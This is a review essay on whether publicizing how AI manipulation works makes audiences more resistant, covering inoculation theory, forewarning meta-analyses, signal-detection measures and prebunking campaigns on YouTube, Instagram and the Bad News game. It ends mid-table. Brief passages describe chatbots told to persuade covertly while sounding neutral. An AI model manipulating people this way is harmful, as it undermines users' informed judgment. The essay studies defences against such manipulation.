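# Does publicizing how AI manipulation works make audiences more resistant?

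## The decision to publicize, and how resistance is measured

AI manipulation is the use of AI to change what people believe or do by means that work best when nobody notices them. A scammer can clone a relative's voice. A political campaign can instruct a chatbot to argue one side while sounding neutral, or have a language model rewrite an advertisement to suit each reader's personality. Specialists often learn how such methods work before the public does, because academics run experiments, companies find abuse of their own products, and governments track foreign propaganda. These specialists then have to decide how much to make public.

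Publicity can have three effects, often more than one at once. It can produce resistance, so that a manipulative message changes people's beliefs, attitudes or actions less. It can produce general distrust, which makes people more ready to reject everything, true or false. And it can produce attacker uplift, where manipulators use the published material to reach more people, influence them more or spend less. Resistance is the reason to publish, and the other two effects are drawbacks. Distrust can itself help wrongdoers, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can more easily dismiss it as a fake once everybody knows that fakes exist. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend.

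How large the costs are depends partly on how much comes out. It helps to separate three levels of disclosure:

1. That a technique exists. Before some of their participants talked to a chatbot, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed them a short notice that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. A manipulator learns next to nothing from that.
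2. How it works in outline. The same paper contains a description of the set-up: the researchers instructed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to shift people's views on housing policy, using facts in some conversations and emotional appeals in others. A reader with some skill could build something similar.
3. Enough detail to use it. This would mean releasing, for example, the exact instructions that persuaded best, the software for running thousands of such conversations at once, or a model that its developers had trained to persuade.

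The line between outlining a technique and explaining how to reproduce it isn't sharp. A good outline gives an imitator most of what they need when the whole technique is a paragraph of instructions to a commercial chatbot, but it leaves them a lot of work when the technique depends on a specially trained model.

Decision-makers can also expect precise numbers about how publicity affects audiences, but only rough guesses about how much it helps attackers. Experimenters can randomly assign people to get a warning or not, then measure their resistance and distrust within the hour. Nobody can randomly assign propagandists to read a paper or not, so the evidence about how much a paper helps them comes mostly from case histories and argument.

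### Why knowing might protect people

Long before AI, psychologists had reasons to expect that learning how manipulation works would help protect people from it. The oldest body of work is inoculation theory, which dates from the early 1960s and is modelled on vaccination. Some beliefs are so widely shared that people rarely hear them disputed, which leaves them confident in those beliefs but unprepared to defend them. An inoculation has two parts. The first, threat, makes the person realize that the belief is open to attack, which motivates them to defend it. The second, refutation, shows them a weakened version of the attack and explains why it fails.

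In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961), who originated the theory, tested it on 168 students at the University of Illinois. He chose four health beliefs that students took for granted, such as that everyone should see a doctor once a year. With neither defence nor attack, belief averaged 12.44 on a 15-point scale. A 600-word attack on an undefended belief lowered the average to 9.94. Students who had first read a refutation of the same arguments averaged 12.16 after the attack. But when the attack used new arguments, students who had read a refutation averaged 9.96, about the same as with no defence.

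Two earlier studies had found protection against new arguments as well, but they left two days or a week between the defence and the attack, whereas here both took place in one sitting. McGuire guessed that people need time to find support for a belief they have never had to defend. Consistent with this, students who read supporting arguments alongside the refutation resisted new arguments much better, scoring about 11.25.

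In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands, who faced the attack on their beliefs two to seven days after the defence. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, by 2.22 among students with no preparation, and by 2.40 among those who had read only supporting arguments. Inoculation prevented a little over a third of the drop seen without preparation. The protection was clear for beliefs about the value of education, but on the benefits of antibiotics, inoculated students did not differ significantly from unprepared ones.

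In the pilot test, none of the original truisms still had the near-universal agreement that the design required. McGuire himself doubted whether his results would carry over to beliefs that people already know to be controversial, and political manipulation mostly targets such beliefs.

Consumer research offers a different explanation. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier theories had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. Manika, Gregory-Smith and Papagiannidis, in *The influence of prior knowledge structures on website attitudes and behavioral intentions*, list the three kinds of knowledge that the model says a person has before any persuasion attempt begins: knowledge of the topic, of persuasion, and of the agent doing the persuading. Someone buying a used car may know about engines, sales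 tricks, and this particular dealer. Once the buyer recognizes "only today at this price" as a trick, they treat it as evidence about the dealer rather than the price. Publicity about AI manipulation would likewise work by teaching people about tactics and a new kind of agent, and it need not strengthen any particular belief.

The meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) pools the results of studies spanning more than 25 years. In most of them, people with more persuasion knowledge coped more actively and judged the marketer's actions less favorably, but the findings vary considerably. Some variation is to be expected under the model, because coping with a tactic can mean more than refusing it. A buyer who sees through a car dealer's tactic may still decide that the car is worth the money.

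### Forewarning

A forewarning tells people that someone is about to try to persuade them, with or without saying how. It can give them less than inoculation, which provides arguments, or persuasion knowledge, which provides an understanding of tactics. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reports two meta-analyses of experiments on forewarning, one of attitudes measured after the warning but before the message, and the other of attitudes measured after the message.

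Across 20 experiments, people warned of a persuasive message shifted towards its position by 0.37 standard deviations before hearing it. Wood and Quinn suggest that people who expect to be persuaded concede early to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift was larger when the speaker was reputed to be an expert, and it mostly disappeared if the experimenter cancelled the message. Announcements that describe an AI system as irresistibly persuasive might cause the same shift. It would probably not last, because once people in the experiments had heard the message, its reputed persuasiveness made no difference to the warning's effect.

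After people received the message, the effect reversed. In 17 experiments, the message moved warned people 0.38 standard deviations less than unwarned people. This is the result that supports publicizing how AI manipulation works, and its details bear on how to do it.

- On topics with immediate consequences for the listener the effect was large (0.92 standard deviations less movement), and on other topics it was absent (0.01).
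- A distracting task between warning and message wiped the effect out. Listing one's thoughts in the interval seemed to strengthen it.
- Warnings that mentioned only the intent to persuade worked about as well (0.45) as warnings that gave the topic and position (0.42) or all three (0.39).

The first two findings suggest that warned people resist by mentally arguing against the message, which takes motivation and attention. Someone scrolling through a feed late in the evening may have neither. The third finding, that extra detail did not make audiences more resistant, is relevant to how much to disclose. It comes from a comparison between small groups of studies, and the detail concerned what the speaker would argue, not how a technique works. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the public needs the particulars to be safe.

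The warnings all came within fifteen minutes of the message, whereas a newspaper article about voice cloning comes weeks or years before a phone call that uses it. The messages also all argued against what listeners already thought, so the experiments did not test manipulation that flatters people's existing views, which is presumably easier. Wood and Quinn found no sign that the strength of a message's arguments altered the effect of a warning. With so few experiments this is weak evidence, but it hints that warned people may resist good arguments roughly as much as bad ones.

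### A technique or a particular claim

Prebunking is any explanation or refutation that people get before they encounter misleading content. Inoculation is its best-studied form. A prebunk can target a particular claim or a manipulation technique, and the two work differently enough that evidence for one does not automatically apply to the other.

Suppose an election authority expects a fake recording in which a candidate admits to taking bribes. It can prebunk the claim by announcing that such a recording may appear and will be false, and explaining how anyone can check. Or it can prebunk the technique by explaining that a short sample of speech is enough to make a candidate appear to say anything, and showing a harmless example. Prebunking the claim can help only if the authority correctly predicts what the recording will be about. Prebunking the technique also covers recordings no one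 predicted, but listeners then have to recognize on their own, as they listen, that a recording was made this way.

McGuire's original treatments addressed specific claims, and the drop from 12.16 to 9.96 when the arguments changed shows how narrow that protection can be. Most modern prebunking teaches manipulation techniques instead, which Fransen and colleagues think changes the mechanism. Classic inoculation strengthens a person's existing belief about one topic, while a lesson in techniques is supposed to help people notice that a message is manipulative. Fransen and colleagues also warn that misleading information may influence people's beliefs even when they know it is misleading.

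Publicity about AI manipulation nearly always describes techniques, because researchers and companies can explain what a system does long before anyone knows which false claims it will produce. The successful replication of the 1961 experiment is therefore only indirect evidence that such publicity works. The studies of warnings and persuasion knowledge are more relevant.

### From hearing about a technique to acting differently

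For publicity to do any good, it has to lead to recognition, then resistance, then action. In the cloned voice example, a man reads that scammers can imitate a relative's voice. Months later he answers the phone and hears what sounds like his daughter crying and asking for money. Recognition is the ability to name or spot a technique, so he has to realize the voice may be fake. Resistance means he is less convinced or less frightened than he would have been without the warning. Action means he hangs up and calls his daughter's own number.

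Each step can fail by itself. He might score full marks on a quiz about voice cloning and never think of it during the call. He might suspect a fake but be too frightened to reason about it. He might be nearly sure the call is fake and pay anyway, in case he is wrong. The losses also multiply. If a campaign reaches 40% of the public, half of those people recognize the technique when they meet it, and half of those who recognize it resist, then one person in ten has benefited, even though the campaign may have greatly improved recognition in tests.

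Researchers tend to measure a lesson's early effects, such as recognition, because they are easier to measure. A multiple-choice question after the lesson tests recognition. To test resistance, an experimenter has to expose people to a manipulative message and compare the beliefs of those who had the lesson with the beliefs of those who did not. To test action, the experimenter has to record a behavior such as a purchase, a vote or a donation. In one of their experiments, Orchinik and Rand had participants choose between two charities for a $100 donation, but they averaged that choice with four attitude questions, so their main result does not isolate the donation choice.

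The 1961 experiment is evidence that measuring belief only before an attack can lead an evaluator to recommend the wrong treatment. Before the attack, students who had read only supporting arguments had the strongest belief of any group, at 13.48, and those who had read only refutations had the weakest, at 11.30. After the attack, belief in the first group fell to about 10.5, while belief in the second was 12.16 when the attack used arguments they had seen refuted.

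In advertising, the links do seem to move together. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, pooled 61 papers on labels that tell readers a piece of content is paid for. The labels raised recognition, persuasion knowledge and resistance, but lowered the credibility of the content and people's evaluation of its source. Those lower ratings may be desirable for a paid post. But the label sits on the message itself, so readers don't have to remember or spot anything, which is the hardest link in the voice-cloning case.

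In the forewarning experiments, warnings that named no technique still made people more resistant. So resistance after a publicity campaign does not show that people have learned to recognize manipulation techniques. They may just have become more suspicious, and whether that is good depends on what else they now reject.

### Telling discernment from general distrust

Discernment is the ability to tell false or manipulative content from true or fair content. To measure it, researchers have to show people both kinds. If they show only fakes, a person who now calls everything fake gets the same excellent score as a person who has learned to spot fakes. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) point out in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that misinformation researchers have not always included true items.

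Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of memory and perception, separates discernment from general distrust. In this model, each item gives the viewer some impression of how fake it looks. Fakes look more fake on average than true items, but the bell curves for the two groups overlap. The viewer picks a cut-off and flags everything beyond it. Discernment is the distance between the curves, and general distrust is where the viewer puts the cut-off, which can shift without the curves moving.

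Call a flagged fake a hit and a flagged true item a false alarm. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. Then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A higher d′ means better discernment, and a d′ of 0 means the viewer is guessing. This d′ is unrelated to the d that meta-analysts use to express differences between groups. The cut-off is c. When c is 0, the viewer leans neither way, and the further c falls below 0, the more readily the viewer flags everything.

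Suppose people flag 60% of fakes and 30% of true items before a training course. Then d′ = 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78, and c = −½(0.253 − 0.524) = 0.14. After the course they flag 75% of fakes and 46% of true items, so d′ = 0.674 − (−0.100) = 0.77, and c = −½(0.674 − 0.100) = −0.29. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a course that did teach people to tell fakes from true items.

| | Before | After | After a course that worked |
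|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged (hits) | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| True items flagged (false alarms) | 30% | 46% | 30% |
| d′ (discernment) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| c (cut-off) | 0.14 | −0.29 | −0.08 |

Graduates of the first course have become more distrustful but no better at telling fakes from real content. Because they distrust more, they catch a quarter more fakes than they used to, and a press release could truthfully report that increase.

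Whether a lower cut-off does harm depends on how common fakes are in what people normally see. In a feed of 1,000 items of which 100 are fake, the change in the table catches 15 more fakes and rejects 144 more true items. In a spam folder where 800 of the 1,000 are fake, it catches 120 more fakes and rejects 32 more true items, which most people would accept. Lowering the cut-off can therefore be a sensible reaction to learning that fakes are common, but it is a bad one where they are rare. A publicity campaign that makes a rare technique sound ubiquitous encourages people to lower their cut-off when they shouldn't.

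Many studies ask people to rate items, say from 1 (unreliable) to 7 (reliable), and measure discernment as the average rating of true items minus that of fakes. Higham and colleagues used a model to show that this difference can change even when people's ability to tell true items from fakes does not. They kept the bell curves for true and fake items one standard deviation apart and changed only how the simulated participants used the scale. The difference was 1.00 when participants spread their ratings over the scale, 2.18 when they gave mostly 1s and 7s, and 1.18 in a third case. Higham and colleagues recommend using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake. It barely changed across the three cases. Much of the dispute over whether games about misinformation raise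 discernment stems from this choice of measure.

This literature is easy to misread because Higham and colleagues reverse the scoring used above, counting a hit when someone calls a true item true. Growing distrust therefore raises the cut-off in their scoring, rather than lowering c.

The worry about distrust also has experimental support. Higham and colleagues cite an experiment by van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme in which warnings about misinformation lowered people's credibility ratings of authentic news. The corresponding test is harder to design for persuasive chatbots because a conversation is seldom simply true or false. The closest equivalent to authentic news would be an accurate chatbot with something useful to teach, and the test would be whether warned people still learn from it.

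## Short videos about manipulation techniques on YouTube and Instagram

The lessons about manipulation that have reached the most people are probably short animated advertisements. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed five of them with university psychologists, and the campaigns that followed have reached more than a hundred million people. The original videos last about a minute and a half, and each covers one technique:

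- emotional language that stirs up fear or outrage
- incoherence, where someone makes arguments that can't all be true
- false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others
- scapegoating
- ad hominem attacks, which go after a person instead of an argument

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes how each video inoculates viewers. The video opens with a warning that someone may try to mislead the viewer, which supplies the threat in McGuire's theory. It then explains the trick and how to refute it. It ends with a harmless and usually funny example, which the researchers call a microdose. The video on incoherence borrows its example from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers kept politics out of the examples so that viewers would not feel the video was attacking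 their side.

The videos disclose the techniques only in outline, which teaches manipulators almost nothing, because techniques such as scapegoating are much older than YouTube. The techniques' age also limits how much the videos can help against AI. They may help people resist a language model that mass-produces frightening headlines, but a chatbot can persuade with carefully selected facts, as in some of Orchinik and Rand's conversations, without using any of the five techniques.

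### Six randomized studies

Roozenbeek and colleagues first tested the videos on 6,464 Americans in six online experiments, one for each of the five videos plus a repeat of the emotional language experiment. Participants watched either an inoculation video or a video about freezer burn. They then saw ten invented social media posts, each randomly shown in a manipulative or a neutral version, and rated how far each post used the technique, how trustworthy it was and how likely they were to share it.

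All five videos made people better at telling which posts used the technique, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. Averaged across the first five experiments, the gain was 0.50 for recognition, but only 0.21 for judging which posts to trust and 0.17 for choosing which to share. The scapegoating video had no significant effect on trust or sharing.

So the effect on trust in the post is less than half the effect on recognizing the technique. The conditions were also about as favorable as possible, since participants had just watched the video, the questionnaire asked them about the technique, and the sharing was hypothetical. The scores are differences between average ratings, the measure that Higham and colleagues criticize.

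### One question on YouTube

For the field study, the researchers ran two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as skippable YouTube ads aimed at American adults who had recently watched a political or news video. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. A random 30% of them got a single question within a day, typically about 18 hours after the ad. They were shown a headline, such as "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem", and were asked which technique it contained, with four possible answers. Similar users who had not seen the ad got the same question. In total, 22,632 people answered.

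Viewers of the ads chose the right answer about 5 percentage points more often. The effect was 0.09 on a scale called Cohen's h, which corresponds to at most 4.5 points. This was just below 0.10, which the researchers had set before the study as the smallest effect of interest. The effect was larger for the video on false dichotomies (0.13) than for the one on emotional language (0.05), and it ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 for single headlines.

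This is a good result for an advertisement. The University of Cambridge noted in its announcement that YouTube ads typically raise brand awareness by no more than 1% in surveys of this size. Each view cost about five cents, or roughly a dollar for every additional person who could name the technique the next day.

Every headline in the test was manipulative, so the result could reflect general distrust rather than a better ability to tell manipulative headlines from others. The treated group also included only people who had chosen not to skip the ad, while the control group had no such filter, so the two groups may have differed in patience.

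### The Instagram quiz

A newer study found a much bigger effect, but it also has a much bigger problem with selection. For *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues made a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, with the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as the weakened example. In February 2025 they showed it as an ad to 375,597 Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. One to ten days later, they used Instagram's poll feature to ask which technique a fictitious headline used.

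The poll allowed one question with two possible answers, "fearmongering" and "false dilemma". In the treatment group, 59.55% of the 403 respondents correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.21% of the 403 in the control group. The gap of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 15 to 28) is unlikely to be due to chance.

The problem is how the researchers selected the two groups. Instagram does not let advertisers assign users at random, so they reserved users born in April, July or October for the control group, which is a reasonable substitute. But they then asked the question only of treated users who had watched at least half of the video. According to the *Campaign data appendix*, these were 45,285 people, or 12% of everyone the ad reached. The control group had no such requirement, so the study compares young people who chose to watch an ad about manipulation with young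 people in general.

Different sorts of people probably answered the poll in the two groups, which makes the response rate below 1% a problem for the comparison. Treated users were about 2.6 times as likely to answer (about 1 in 110, against 1 in 290 controls), which suggests that the treated group contained more people who like to interact with ads. That difference could also explain why the treated group was about three times as likely to click a link to learn more about inoculation (0.31% against 0.11%), a result that van der Linden and colleagues count as evidence that the video changed behavior.

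Guessing would give 50%, yet only 38% of the controls answered correctly, and a pilot with 69 controls gave the same figure, so something was pushing people towards "false dilemma". The researchers had put the correct answer on the left so that only a deliberate response would select it. Careless taps may have landed on the right-hand answer and counted as errors, in which case part of the gap measures attention. A viewer who remembered only that the ad was about fear could also have picked the correct label without being any better at noticing fearmongering in a feed. There is also no way to know how typical the result is, because the test used only one headline, and on YouTube the effect ranged from none to fairly large depending on the headline.

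If the video caused the whole gap, the average gain across everyone it reached would be about 2.6 points, because only 12% of them watched half of it. Detecting that gain by polling people whether or not they had watched would take around 7,500 answers in each group instead of 400. That is a practical reason for the design, and van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that such designs often show the best case. Recruiting the controls from people who had watched half of an unrelated ad would improve the design without needing as many answers.

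Google's Jigsaw paid for the study and the campaign. Three of the five authors work for Reality Team, which helped run the campaign, and the other two have received research money from Jigsaw. One author of the YouTube study worked at Jigsaw. Someone with no stake in the campaigns might have chosen a stricter comparison, though these ties don't make the numbers wrong, and researchers from the same circle have also published failures.

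### How long the effect lasts

Van der Linden and colleagues polled both groups again five months after the ad. The treatment group had 244 respondents and the control group had 432, probably not the same people as before. The treatment group scored 66.39% and the control group 43.98%, a gap of 22 points. This suggests that the effect of the 19-second video had not faded after five months.

That would be remarkable, because other experiments find that such effects fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough of these studies, with five experiments and 11,759 participants. Jigsaw and the British government helped fund it. The experiments used a text warning people about a misleading petition on climate science, the game *Bad News*, in which players pose as producers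 of fake news, and a 30-second version of the video on emotional language. The table shows the advantage of inoculated people over controls, in standard deviations. A booster is a second treatment about ten days after the first.

| | Same day | 8–9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
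| Video | 0.30 | not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The rows measure different things, so each is better read on its own. The text had lost about half its effect after eight days but still had some after a month. The game's effect was no longer statistically detectable after nine days, but that experiment had fewer participants than planned, so a small remaining effect could have gone undetected.

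The video's effect appears to last the longest of the three, but everyone in that experiment had taken a test right after watching. In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) gave some viewers a test straight after a video and others none. Two days later, the viewers who had taken the early test were still 0.42 standard deviations better than controls at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones. Those who had not were only 0.01 better. Practice seems to help viewers remember the lesson, and ordinary viewers of an ad don't get any.

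This probably explains why Maertens and colleagues give two answers about how long video works. They report in their abstract that it can remain effective for a month, but write in their discussion section that the effect is no longer significant within two weeks unless people get a booster. The month applies to people who rehearsed. For someone who sees the ad only once, the effect may be gone within two days.

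Maertens and colleagues compared two boosters, one that repeated the explanation without the alarming music and one that kept the music and warnings but explained nothing. After 29 days, people who had seen the explanatory booster were 0.44 standard deviations ahead of controls. Those who had seen the alarming one were 0.26 ahead, hardly better than people who had no booster (0.23). Memory of the lesson predicted people's resistance better than how motivated they felt. Warnings alone were enough in older forewarning experiments, where the message followed within minutes, but resistance over weeks seems to depend on remembering the explanation. Maertens and colleagues also found that most of the loss of resistance comes early, which counts against McGuire's guess that resistance needs a few days to develop.

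The five-month result is hard to reconcile with the decay experiments. The Instagram researchers suggest that a lesson about a single technique is easier to remember, but the videos in the decay experiments taught the same single technique. A simpler explanation is that the gap was partly there from the start. People who choose to watch ads about manipulation may already be better at such quizzes, and that difference would not fade over five months. Viewers may also have remembered the word "fearmongering" for much longer than they kept any skill in judging posts. The study can't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence that a short video protects anyone for months.

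### Sharing on real and simulated feeds

The studies so far measured how people answered questions. The largest test of what people do is *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025). The researchers identified 967,640 Twitter accounts that followed people whose posts other users had flagged as misinformation. In two campaigns, in 2021 and 2022, they aimed the emotional-language video at half of these accounts and a video about children's learning at the other half, then tracked what both groups posted.

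The researchers found no meaningful change. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of the tweets with links in each group linked to unreliable news sites. The treated group also did not express less anger or fear in its posts. A follow-up survey also found no effect, but only 68 people gave usable answers.

Hardly any of the tracked accounts saw the video, so this result isn't good evidence that it fails. For privacy reasons, Twitter showed the ads to only about 30% of the accounts on the researchers' lists and filled the rest of the audience with similar users. About a quarter of the listed accounts that were shown the ads watched the video. That means at most 7.5% of the tracked accounts had seen it, and the researchers could not tell which ones. If the video had halved the sharing of unreliable links among viewers, the rate for the whole group would have fallen only from 0.47% to about 0.45%.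 The researchers call the result a failure to deliver the treatment rather than a true null result.

They also compared the groups over different periods, from one hour around the start of the campaign to the full run. Depending on the period, some differences became significant, others vanished and a few reversed. A researcher who chose the period after seeing the results could therefore have reported a success.

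*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports four randomized experiments that avoided the delivery problem by using a mock social network the researchers built themselves. As the 3,832 participants scrolled through the feed, it recorded what they liked and shared and how long they looked at each post. Partway down, they were shown a video they could not skip, either the emotional-language video or one on a neutral topic such as bananas.

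- In two experiments the feed contained real tweets. The video had no effect on sharing or liking emotional ones.
- In another, it contained the invented posts from the 2022 laboratory studies, covering all five techniques. The video did not reduce sharing of the emotionally manipulative posts.
- In the last, the only manipulative posts were emotional ones. Here the video did reduce sharing of them, by 0.16 standard deviations.

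One objection to the null results with real tweets is that an emotional tweet isn't necessarily manipulative, and the video shouldn't put people off every emotional post. But this doesn't explain the result of the experiment with all five techniques, where the emotional posts were the ones laboratory viewers had learned to spot. Wang and colleagues think the problem is transfer, since people can apply a lesson when a question reminds them of it but often fail to when nothing does. A real feed is more distracting than the one they used, and the manipulative posts may come days after the video. However, they didn't ask what people believed, so the video may have made some viewers more skeptical of posts they still shared.

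Videos may also be able to change the sharing habits of only a few people. As the Twitter researchers point out, most users rarely share misinformation, and many of those who do are acting out of partisanship or habit. Such people may already know that a post is manipulative. The Twitter paper also discusses an experiment by Lees and colleagues in which people who took a quiz about spotting online trolls retweeted less for a week. But they retweeted less of everything, which might reflect general distrust.

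### Jigsaw's larger campaigns

Google expanded its campaigns before this evidence was available. In 2022 it ran videos in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to counter hostile stories about refugees. The videos had 38 million views, according to a Jigsaw blog post cited by Gizmodo. They addressed particular narratives, but the later campaigns returned to techniques. The results of those later campaigns come mostly from Moonshot, which ran them with Google and Jigsaw. The averages below are from Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* and show how much better viewers were than non-viewers at identifying a technique.

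| Campaign | Main audience | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2023 | ages 18–55 | 5.4% |
| Indonesia, 2023 | ages 18–34, Java | 1.8% |
| Five EU countries, 2024 | ages 45 and over | 1.5% |
| Ukraine, 2024 | ages 18–55, later all adults | 8.7% |

The best-documented campaign ran in Europe around the European Parliament elections in June 2024. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* reports that it reached over 120 million people. The videos covered scapegoating, discrediting and decontextualization (presenting material out of its original context), which here included showing AI-generated content without explanation. YouTube asked 304,565 people one question within two days, and viewers did 1.53% better on average. The video on discrediting had no effect in Germany, and in Poland only the one on decontextualization worked.

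Moonshot estimates from this that more than 1.5 million people became better at recognizing manipulation. The arithmetic is fair, but the estimate assumes that the small share who answered the survey represent everyone who saw an ad, and it counts people who could name a technique within two days. Moonshot also ran a laboratory study with over 19,000 people in 12 countries and reports almost the same gain, 1.61%. However, it divided the laboratory results by six to get that figure, because earlier research had found effects about six times as large in the laboratory as in the field, so the agreement is much weaker support than it seems.

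The campaign in Ukraine did best, particularly its video on astroturfing (faking grassroots support), with a gain of 17.8%. Moonshot credits local influencers, humor and a subject that mattered to people at war. It also suggests that the video gave Ukrainians a word for something they already knew from experience. That is plausible, and a new word is useful if it helps people talk about what they see. But it also means that the largest gain in any of these campaigns may come partly from viewers learning a new term.

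Like the first YouTube study, the campaign surveys could not show whether the videos made people distrust posts in general, which is a real possibility. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested six newer videos on about 3,200 people in Britain, using both manipulative and ordinary posts. All six videos made people more likely to detect manipulation in the manipulative posts. Only two, on polarization and on straw man arguments, made people better at telling the two kinds of post apart, and a video on moving the goalposts appeared to make viewers more distrustful of both.

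## The Bad News game and the dispute over what players learn

The longest debate about whether prebunking teaches discernment or only distrust concerns the online game *Bad News*. Psychologists at the University of Cambridge developed it with DROG, a Dutch media platform. Players pose as producers of disinformation and practise the techniques, which makes the game the clearest case of teaching the public about manipulation by having people do it. People have played it more than a million times.

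### Six badges in fifteen minutes

Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, describe a game that runs in a web browser and takes about 15 minutes. The player starts as an anonymous social media user and ends up running a fictional fake news empire. Two meters show the player's follower count and credibility. At each step the player sees a short text, a headline or a meme and picks one of several responses. The player gains followers and credibility by responding as a real producer of disinformation would, loses some of both by behaving like an honest journalist, and loses credibility by lying too blatantly. A player whose credibility falls to zero loses the game.

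There are six scenarios, and each ends with a badge for one technique:

- impersonation, such as copying a celebrity's account with a slightly different username
- emotional content that plays on fear, anger or empathy
- polarization, which inflames existing tensions between groups
- conspiracy theories, which blame events on a small secret elite
- discrediting opponents, by attacking critics or denying everything
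- trolling, which baits people into reacting

Like the videos, the game discloses techniques in outline, but it adds practice. The practice is based on McGuire's prediction that people would be better protected if they came up with arguments themselves than if they only read them. *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about Covid-19 that covers three techniques, works nearly the same way. The British government, the World Health Organization and the United Nations have supported it.

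### The first results

Roozenbeek and van der Linden recruited players through a press release and asked them to rate the reliability of several posts before and after the game. About 14,000 people completed both sets of ratings in early 2018. In one fake post, an imitation HBO account announced that a pay dispute would delay the last season of *Game of Thrones*. Ratings of the fake posts fell by 0.30 standard deviations or more, while ratings of two real news items hardly changed. But the players were volunteers, three quarters of them men, and the study had no control group.

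In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) randomly assigned 198 people to play either *Bad News* or, as a control, *Tetris*. On a 7-point scale, the average reliability rating of 18 fake posts fell by 0.45 points among *Bad News* players and by 0.09 among *Tetris* players, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. *Bad News* players also became more confident in their judgments. Basol and colleagues concluded that the game had worked, but acknowledged they could not tell whether players had become better at recognizing real news.

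The researchers were reassured that confidence rose only among players whose ratings had moved in the right direction. But a growing distrust of all posts would also have lowered players' ratings of fake ones. Participants had rated three true posts as well, but the paper left those ratings out.

### What an ROC curve shows

Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves can separate discernment from general distrust when people have rated posts on a scale, for example from 1 (unreliable) to 7 (reliable). Researchers first count only a rating of 1 as flagging a post as fake, and calculate the share of true posts and the share of fakes that people flagged. Those shares make one point on a graph, with flagged true posts along the bottom and flagged fakes up the side. Counting both 1 and 2 as flags gives a second point, higher up and further right. Continuing up to a rating of 6 gives six points,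 and the line through them is the ROC curve.

People who guess flag fake and true posts equally often, so their curve is a straight diagonal. The better people are at telling the two apart, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner, where they would flag every fake and no true post. General distrust makes people flag more of both, which moves the points up and to the right along the same curve.

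Of the two imaginary training courses in the earlier table of d′ and c, the one that only increased distrust moved people along practically the same curve, with an area under it of about 0.71. The one that worked moved them to a curve with an area of about 0.80. An area of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect discernment.

A separate index, B″D, measures distrust. If people accept a share *a* of the true posts and a share *b* of the fakes, then

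B″D = [(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab] / [(1 − a)(1 − b) + ab]

The score runs from −1, for people who believe everything, to 1, for people who reject everything. In the example, it rises from −0.22 to 0.44 after the course that made people more distrustful, and from −0.22 to 0.13 after the course that worked.

### The 2023 re-analysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied these measures to five papers, four on *Bad News* and one on *Go Viral!*. They included every study they could find that tested such a game, collected ratings of both true and fake items, and had raw data they could obtain. The table shows results for people who played one of the two games. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Where there were several later tests, "after" is their average.

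| Experiment | Players | Area under the curve, before and after | Distrust (B″D), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2018 online survey | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91* | −0.09, 0.04* |
| *Bad News* against *Tetris* | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24* |
| *Bad News*, post set A | 480 | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.21, 0.36* |
| *Bad News*, post set B | 480 | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.14, 0.17 |
| *Bad News*, tests up to 13 weeks later | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14* |
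| *Bad News*, tests up to 9 weeks later | 54 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.05, 0.20* |
| *Go Viral!*, online survey | 1,771 | 0.89, 0.90* | 0.03, 0.13* |
| *Go Viral!* against *Tetris* | 151 | 0.86, 0.89* | 0.05, 0.21* |

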